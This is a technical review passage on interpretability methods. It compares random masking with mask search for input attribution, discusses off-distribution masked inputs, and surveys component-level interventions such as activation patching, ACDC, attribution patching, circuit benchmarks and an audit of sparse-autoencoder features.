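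If the effects of the parts add up, averaging is much better than picking the best mask sampled, even when the goal is to find the best mask. In the earlier example, five of the 50 regions add 0.2 each to the output. Among 1,000 random masks that keep five regions each, the best almost certainly contains at least three of the relevant regions, but has only a 10% chance of containing four or more. Comparing the average output with and without each region, using the same 1,000 outputs, identifies all five almost every time.

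Searching for a mask works better than ranking parts by their average effects when the parts work in combination. Suppose a model is confident if sentences A and B are both visible, or if C and D are. All four sentences have the same average effect, so picking the top two could select A and C, which together don't make the model confident. A search for the best pair returns either A and B or C and D, although it doesn't reveal that the other pair exists.

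This helps to explain why LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten. LIME gives the most weight to masks that hide little. These resemble the masks in the comprehensiveness test, which leave at least half of the text visible, but they provide little information about what happens when only a few words remain.

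### When the objective is also the test

In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the searches optimised the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores later used to rank them, on the same model and with the same way of hiding words. LIME's regression had a different objective. The results therefore show that local search optimises these scores well, which is useful if the user wants a sufficient or necessary set, but not that its masks are more faithful in any other sense.

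De Cao and colleagues had raised a related objection. They trained a model to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The model counted all the digits, but a search for a sufficient set can return a single 8, because a lone 8 produces the same output. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault. If users want to know which digits the model used, they should define "used" precisely and search for that. This is a fair defence of search as a technique, but researchers have not agreed on such a definition, and in practice they optimise what is easy to measure.

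An independent test would keep the mask but evaluate it under conditions the search could not exploit. The experimenter could fill the hidden area with other values, place the selected pixels on other pictures, or run them through a different model. A synthetic model would also let the experimenter check whether the mask includes the parts known to matter.

### Better starting points for greedy search

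*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* starts greedy search from a good set instead of an empty one. Its main method, TRACE, looks directly for the best mask with exactly $k$ visible regions:

1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw a batch of masks with $k$ regions each, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Query the model on each mask and select the best-scoring ones.
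4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in the selected masks and lower the others.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best mask seen.

The experimenter can use this mask as the explanation or rank the remaining regions with greedy search. This saves queries because the first rounds of greedy search use the most. A second method, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into coarse groups, tests the groups individually and in pairs, and starts from the best candidate. The experimenter can also run either method before PhaseWin, an approximation to greedy search that uses fewer queries.

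The paper tested these methods on images cut into about 64 regions. The table gives results for the paper's "Correct" set of ImageNet photographs. A higher insertion area and a lower deletion area are better.

| Model | Method | Queries | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 4,080 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 3,580 | 0.685 | 0.072 |
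| CLIP RN101 | CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 1,670 | 0.669 | 0.078 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 4,080 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 3,730 | 0.848 | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 1,490 | 0.815 | 0.163 |

On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin matched the insertion area of plain greedy search with about 40% of the queries. CoPAIR followed by greedy search had the highest insertion area, 0.704, after 3,390 queries. On a larger CLIP model, TRACE followed by greedy search raised the insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868 with fewer queries than greedy search alone.

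The gain in insertion did not carry over to deletion, which got worse in every row that uses a new starting point. In these experiments, TRACE optimised the output when only the selected regions are visible, which is what an insertion curve measures. It did not optimise the deletion curve, so deletion is closer to an independent test. Both measures did improve slightly for two vision-language models on questions from the POPE benchmark.

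The paper also used single masks to correct wrong answers from these two models. TRACE's masks corrected 255 of 270 answers (94%) from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++, which optimises its masks with gradients, corrected 73% and 70%. The search maximises the probability of the answer that counts as a success, so this is again a test of the objective itself. The comparison of correction rates doesn't include random search, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from how TRACE updates the weights.

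### How odd inputs distort the answers

Masked inputs are usually off-distribution, meaning they look unlike anything in the model's training data. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, checked this for LIME using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They compared LIME's masked texts with the nearest real texts in the training data. With 20 or more samples, the test found a difference for all 717 texts. A similar comparison with 50 or more samples found a difference for all 188 ImageNet photographs.

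Such a test becomes more sensitive as samples grow, so these results show that a difference exists but not how much harm it does. Rahnama and Boström found that larger differences went with less faithful explanations only in some cases. They suggest replacing the masked copies with real training examples near the input. This would avoid odd inputs, but real examples differ in many ways at once, so the intervention would no longer be controlled.

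Off-distribution images are also a problem for the searches. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX and acknowledges that virtually every masked image it creates is off-distribution.

Hase and colleagues argue that masking does cause the change in a fixed model's output, but that it is unclear what the new output reflects. In their example, a model is trained to classify single words and then tested with a mask token in place of the word. The model never saw this token in training on the task, so its output depends largely on its initial weights and training settings. Explanations of two models that learned the same things from the data could therefore differ, which is not what users expect.

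Such arbitrary answers affect averaging and searching differently. Suppose each masked input adds a random error to the output, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. In a difference in means over 1,000 masks, these errors largely cancel and contribute a standard error of about 0.003. A search that picks the highest of 1,000 outputs favours masks with large positive errors. If the masks were otherwise equally good, the selected mask's error would average about 0.16. Averaging does not help if the errors are all in the same direction, for example if grey patches make every picture look more like a window.

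A gradient search can find far more extreme cases than 1,000 random draws, much as an adversarial attack finds tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Fong and Vedaldi show two such masks. One has structured swirls along the rim of a cup. The other should have hidden a pole but instead added sharp artificial edges to the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns that a mask on a brain scan may likewise lower a network's performance by creating artefacts, without marking the most important pixels.

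### Smoother masks and better replacement values

Fong and Vedaldi's remedies make it harder for a mask to exploit fine detail. A coarse grid and the smoothness penalty rule out intricate patterns, random shifts stop the search from relying on exact pixel positions, and blurring creates fewer sharp edges than a constant colour or noise. Fong and Vedaldi demonstrate the benefit with examples rather than measurements. For random masks, Pihlgren and Främling measured a gain from combining soft edges with regions that follow the image.

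For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words by hiding 20%, 50% or 80% of them at random and measuring how often the model still gave the right answer. The two best methods were blocking attention to the hidden words and replacing them with a mask token. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token.

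Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method, and over ten times slower. The plausible words can lower accuracy by changing a sentence's meaning, even though the resulting texts should look the most natural. The comparison was also uneven, because Hase and colleagues used only one random mask per text for this method, to limit computation, but a majority vote over ten for the others.

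Plausible replacements create another problem for images. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, point out that a good generative model can reconstruct the evidence a mask was supposed to hide, so important pixels get no credit. They used FIDO, a search that learns a probability of replacing each pixel, and tried replacing pixels with knockoffs, which follow the same distribution as the original pixels but are as unrelated to their actual values as possible.

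On handwritten digits, knockoffs gave the best balance between changing the image and keeping a high probability for the original digit. Popescu and colleagues treat a high probability as a sign that the image still looks natural. They also report that knockoffs often resembled a typical example of the same digit. The probability may have stayed high because the replacement restored evidence for that digit.

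### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to include masked inputs in the model's training data. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across the six datasets, and by about 1.5 points at most. It raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of hiding words.

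Training on masked texts also made apparently perfect explanations much rarer. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the texts average about 24 words, so the smallest sets contain only about two. With normal training, random search still found sets that made the model slightly more confident, on average, than the full text did. After training on masked texts, the model was 15.4 points less confident with the best sets than with the full text. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Many of the masks found with normal training probably worked because the masked inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

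Local search kept most of its lead after this training, so its advantage does not come only from exploiting unfamiliar inputs. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 47.8, compared with 36.3 for LIME.

The remedy involves training a new model and explaining that one, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. It also trains the model on random masks, while a search looks for unusual ones. Hase and colleagues tried training on masks chosen by explanation methods, but this took a lot of computation and sometimes produced scores similar to those of normally trained models.

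### Switching off parts of the model

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, avoid replacement values. Their method, ConvAD, works on convolutional networks, in which each internal value depends on a small window of the previous layer. ConvAD sets an internal value to zero if its whole window is hidden, then works out which windows in the next layer are hidden as a result. If the mask hides nothing, the network's output is unchanged.

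They compared ConvAD with masks filled with various constant values, using three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. The results sometimes differed greatly. For one photograph of a platypus, every constant value led to a set of pixels that the network classified as a platypus even though it contained no part of the animal, while ConvAD's set contained some of it.

Chanchal and colleagues then ran an independent test, which most studies of mask search lack. They placed each sufficient set on 100 plain-coloured backgrounds and on 100 photographs of other things, and checked whether the network still gave the original class. They report that ConvAD's sets were 30% to 40% more robust on average. Sets found on one network also worked on another up to 22% more often.

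Such tests have to account for the size of the sets. A variant of an earlier method transferred well between networks, but its sets were on average 242% larger than the next largest, so they left most of each picture visible.

Even ConvAD's sets kept their class on only about 20% of the photographic backgrounds, although every set tested had preserved at least 90% of the original confidence. Plain backgrounds are easier because no class scores much higher than the others on them, so a little evidence can decide the prediction.

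ConvAD requires access to the network's internals, and the current version does not work on Transformers. It also works poorly with scattered masks such as those of LIME, because many windows contain both hidden and visible pixels, and information about the hidden area can leak through. Large blocks of zeros inside a network may differ from anything its later layers received in training, so the method reduces the problem of odd inputs but may not remove it.

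## Random and targeted interventions inside the network

ConvAD switches off internal values of a network to hide part of a picture. Researchers also change internal values to find out which parts of a network produce an output. In that case, they leave the input complete and score components of the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of attribution uses the same techniques as attribution to inputs. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, removed filters from image classifiers to estimate each filter's Shapley value.

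A component can be a neuron, which holds a single number; an attention head, which moves information from one token to another in a transformer; or a connection, often called an edge, which carries one component's output to a later one. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. Because single neurons often have no clear meaning, some researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation measures how strongly it is present in that state.

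### Activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value that the component has on a different prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, which a language model answers with "Spain", and a matching prompt about Beijing. Patching one component takes four steps:

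1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the log-probability of "Spain".
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value and let the later layers respond.
4. Calculate how much the log-probability has changed.

If $x$ is the Barcelona prompt, $x'$ the Beijing prompt and $n$ the component, the effect is

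$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x'))\big) - L(x),$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of "Spain". A large positive effect means that the component carried information that the model needed for its answer.

This is leave-one-out applied to components, so it can miss redundant ones, such as two heads that both pass on the name of the city. Kramár and colleagues also note that later components can compensate for a patched one, which reduces its measured effect. An experimenter can reverse the procedure by running the Beijing prompt and inserting values from the Barcelona run, which tests whether a component is enough to restore "Spain".

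### Random replacements and random choices

"Random" can describe either the replacement value or the choice of component. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses "random ablation" to mean replacing activations with those from another prompt, although its algorithm tests components in a planned order. Other researchers pick components at random and change each by a fixed amount.

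As with inputs, the replacement value affects what the experiment measures. The prompts about Barcelona and Beijing have the same form, so patching changes what the component contributes about the place and leaves most of its other output unchanged. Setting the component to zero removes its entire output, including any constant part that later layers depend on, and can put the network in a state as unusual as one caused by an off-distribution input. A replacement value from an unrelated text falls between these extremes because it is realistic but differs from the original in many ways at once.

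The components an experimenter chooses to patch determine which effects they learn about. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching all of them at one run per second would take about 86 years.

### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), searches greedily for a small circuit. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The divergence is zero if the predictions match exactly.

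1. Start with all connections and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output. Take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on the other prompt.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the remaining incoming connections, then move back to earlier components until nothing is left to test.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the language model GPT-2 Small favours completions above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections for this task, all of which earlier manual research had identified. A run on another task, with the model divided more coarsely, took eight minutes on one graphics processor. Runs with a finer division sometimes took several hours when they kept more than a tenth of the connections.

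Testing connections in sequence makes the result depend on the order. Suppose either of two heads can supply the city's name. When ACDC removes the first, the second supplies the name instead and the output stays the same, so ACDC leaves the first out. Removing the second then changes the output, so ACDC keeps it and reports only one of the two heads. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the results in one of their tasks.

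ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the correct answer. On a task that involves identifying the right person in a sentence, it found these components only at a very low threshold. At that threshold, it kept 443 connections, including some to heads that manual research had not linked to the task.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components without patching any of them. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the rate at which $L$ responds to a tiny change in that output:

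$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes provide the values on both prompts, and one backward pass provides every gradient, regardless of the number of components. The same formula works for connections, where researchers call it edge attribution patching (EAP).

The estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly, but attention often doesn't. Suppose a head's attention to a word is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, with $u=6$ on the original prompt and $u=-2$ on the other. The attention falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. At $u=6$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02, a failure called saturation.

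The gradient can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises $L$ by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the decrease by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems with AtP\*, their improved version. For saturation, they recalculate the attention exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two additional forward passes for all heads together. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. In a 12-layer version of the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and the average over all layers rises to 0.10. The average equals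 the true effect only by coincidence, but it is large enough for the component to reach the shortlist.

A related method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the attention example, averaging along the whole curve would give the exact drop. In a real network, all components change together along the path, so the average still only approximates the effect of changing one component.

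The table gives the cost for one pair of prompts in a 12-layer network with 30,000 components.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every component | 30,002 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 30,002 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| AtP\* | fewer than 4 | 13 |
| EAP-IG with 10 points | about 12 | 10 |
| Attribution patching, then real patching of the top 100 | 102 | 1 |
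| Learned mask with 1,000 training steps | about 1,002 | 1,000 |
| Patching 1,000 random subsets | 1,002 | 0 |

### Confirming the shortlist

Gradient scores predict the effects of interventions that have not been run, so Kramár and colleagues use them to decide which components to patch first. Patching a shortlisted component takes one run and reveals whether the gradient overrated it. Missing a component is a more serious error than overrating one, because components left off the shortlist are never patched and the error goes undetected.

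To measure how often this happens, Kramár and colleagues patched components individually in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, then counted how many passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further. The remaining misses mattered much less when they required a method to find only 90% of the top components, so the failures affect a small minority. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts. These results concern how well the methods rank components, and the study did not test how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

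One alternative was to patch each component with probability $p$ and take the difference in means, as in random masking of inputs. Kramár and colleagues prove that, if components interact only in pairs, this difference equals the component's own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions. A small $p$ therefore approximates patching one component alone, while $p=1/2$ gives the component's average effect when every other component is patched with probability one half. They recommend this method when the effect must be averaged over many prompts and gradients are unreliable, as with whole layers. For a single pair of prompts, they suggest patching fixed blocks of components and then searching the blocks with large effects, much as in group testing.

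Experimenters can also use random subsets to check a shortlist for omissions. They set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* scores and patch random subsets of the rest. A statistical test then gives the smallest effect size that the data can rule out for every remaining component. If that size is small, the shortlist has probably missed nothing important. The test assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could still miss two redundant components.

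### Learned masks and known circuits

A learned mask applies Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game to components inside the network. Each component has a value between 0 and 1 that mixes its original output with the replacement. The experimenter learns these values by gradient steps, then rounds them. Conmy and colleagues adapted an existing method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, and compared it with ACDC and with a gradient score nearly identical to attribution patching.

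They measured how well each method recovered circuits that earlier research had found by hand. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. Poor methods can score below 0.5 because they drew the curves pessimistically.

| Task and replacement value | ACDC | Gradient score | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing documentation for code, other prompt | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
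| The same, zero | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |
| Numbers above 17, other prompt | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| The same, zero | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
| Identifying the right person, other prompt | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| The same, zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |

When Conmy and colleagues substituted activations from another prompt, ACDC performed best on all three tasks. It also performed best when they compared components instead of connections, which is fairer to the other two methods. But when they used a task-specific score instead of the KL divergence, ACDC fell to 0.589 on identifying the right person, while the gradient score reached 0.836.

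The manual circuits may themselves contain errors, so two tiny transformers compiled from known programs provide a cleaner test. ACDC recovered both of their circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 when it used activations from other inputs, and no replacement value was best across all the tests.

### Circuit benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly ask how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit with $k$ connections as

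$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})},$$

where $Y$ is the score on the task. Zero means no improvement over the fully corrupted model, and 1 means full recovery. On MIB, a benchmark from 2025, a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance, with other gradient methods close behind, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

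How researchers assemble a circuit from the scores also matters. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) warns that EAP-IG scores with unstable signs may be mostly noise, and replaces greedy selection with integer linear programming, which finds the best valid circuit of a given size. That circuit is best only according to the estimated scores, so errors in them carry over. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that EAP can miss important interactions and combines gradient scores with learned masks. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program by trial and error to remove connections from a shortlisted graph of GPT-2 Small, and rewards it according to real patching. After training on twelve behaviours, the program also worked on one it was not trained on.

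The methods differ more when circuits are small. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) limited each method to three to ten connections and checked whether these included the ones a separate geometric analysis had identified. EAP-IG included them all for eight of eight sets of inputs under one measure of the output and for seven under another. ACDC did so for seven sets and plain EAP for four. These results show only how well the two kinds of analysis agree, because neither is known to be correct.

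A more faithful circuit is not always better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. In one set of comparisons, the circuit with the better KL divergence performed worse on new data in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for a learned mask. As with mask search on inputs, the objective can reward a circuit for fitting the particular test.

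### Random circuits as controls

Keeping a few connections may preserve some behaviour whichever ones the experimenter keeps, so a circuit needs to be compared with random circuits of equal size. A circuit that is no better than a random draw has a 1% chance of outperforming every one of 99 random circuits.

But random circuits can be too easy to beat. A random draw of 68 of GPT-2 Small's connections has less than a 1% chance of containing an unbroken path from input to output, so almost every random circuit would score the same as an empty one. A more demanding control would use random circuits that have complete paths and as many connections in each layer as the selected circuit, or replace only some of the selected connections with random ones.

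Conmy and colleagues randomised the model instead of the circuit, running the methods on a small transformer that continues repeated sequences and on a copy with shuffled weights that had lost this ability. All methods did much better on the trained model. But when the replacement values were zeros, the gradient score and the learned mask also found circuits in the shuffled copy that imitated that copy's output well. This suggests these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

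For single components, the control is a random component of the same kind. It has to be active on the input, because switching off an inactive component has no effect.

### An audit of sparse-autoencoder features

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used such controls to test features linked to wrong answers in two versions of the language model Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They narrowed 81,304 candidate features to 55 by selecting those that predicted errors, discarding those that mainly tracked the format, answer letter or topic, and keeping those that pointed most strongly towards or away from the correct letter.

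The audit set each feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, on up to ten test prompts where that feature was most active. It made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. The outcome was the answer margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. The table gives the average absolute change in this margin, with 95% intervals where the audit reports them.

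| Where the edit was made | Selected | Random | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.023 | 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017) |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.058 | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |
| Question and options, pooled | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.041 (0.014 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048) |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | −0.083 (−0.118 to −0.047) | – |

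When results for the question and the options are pooled, editing selected features moved the margin more than editing random ones. The advantage is small. A shift of 0.187 changes the odds between the two letters by a factor of about 1.21, and a shift of 0.146 changes them by a factor of about 1.16. After adjusting for edit size, how often the feature is active, the dataset and several other differences, the advantage is clear only for the answer options. Edit size alone probably doesn't explain why the difference shrank, because the typical edit to a selected feature was smaller than the typical edit to a random one.

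At the last token, selected features moved the margin less than random ones. This is surprising because Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected features for their direct influence on the predicted letter, and only the last token feeds directly into that letter. The filter against format and letter effects may have removed the features that matter most there. An adapted version of HalluSAE, a rival method without this filter, chose features that moved the margin by 1.760 at the last token, but 95.5% of the features it used failed the filter in every setting where it used them. HalluSAE's features were also active on 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.13% for the random features, so the random features are a poor match for them.

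Larger shifts rarely corrected an answer. In the question and options, edits to HalluSAE's selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, against 0.058% for random features, a difference of 0.132 percentage points (0.024 to 0.257). But these rates count all five edits to the same feature and prompt separately. When each combination of feature and prompt is counted once, selected features corrected 14 of 8,256 (0.17%) and random features 8 of 5,709 (0.14%), so the selected features did not correct errors at a detectably higher rate. Edits to selected features also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones, about as many as the 35 they corrected.

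The effects were also inconsistent. Raising a selected feature by four standard deviations moved the margin by 0.268 on average, compared with 0.164 for one standard deviation, but the shift grew steadily in only 51.8% of cases. The direction of the effect was unstable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

Random features also served as a control for prediction. A classifier using HalluSAE's features separated wrong answers from right ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.775, compared with 0.761 when it used random active features. Most of the information about errors was therefore available without selecting particular features.

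A targeted intervention can measure a component's effect exactly, but it can't show whether that effect is unusual. The selected features moved the margin by almost the same amount in the question (0.158) and at the last token (0.154). We need the random features to see that this effect is slightly larger than an ordinary active feature's in the question, but much smaller than an ordinary active feature's at the last token.
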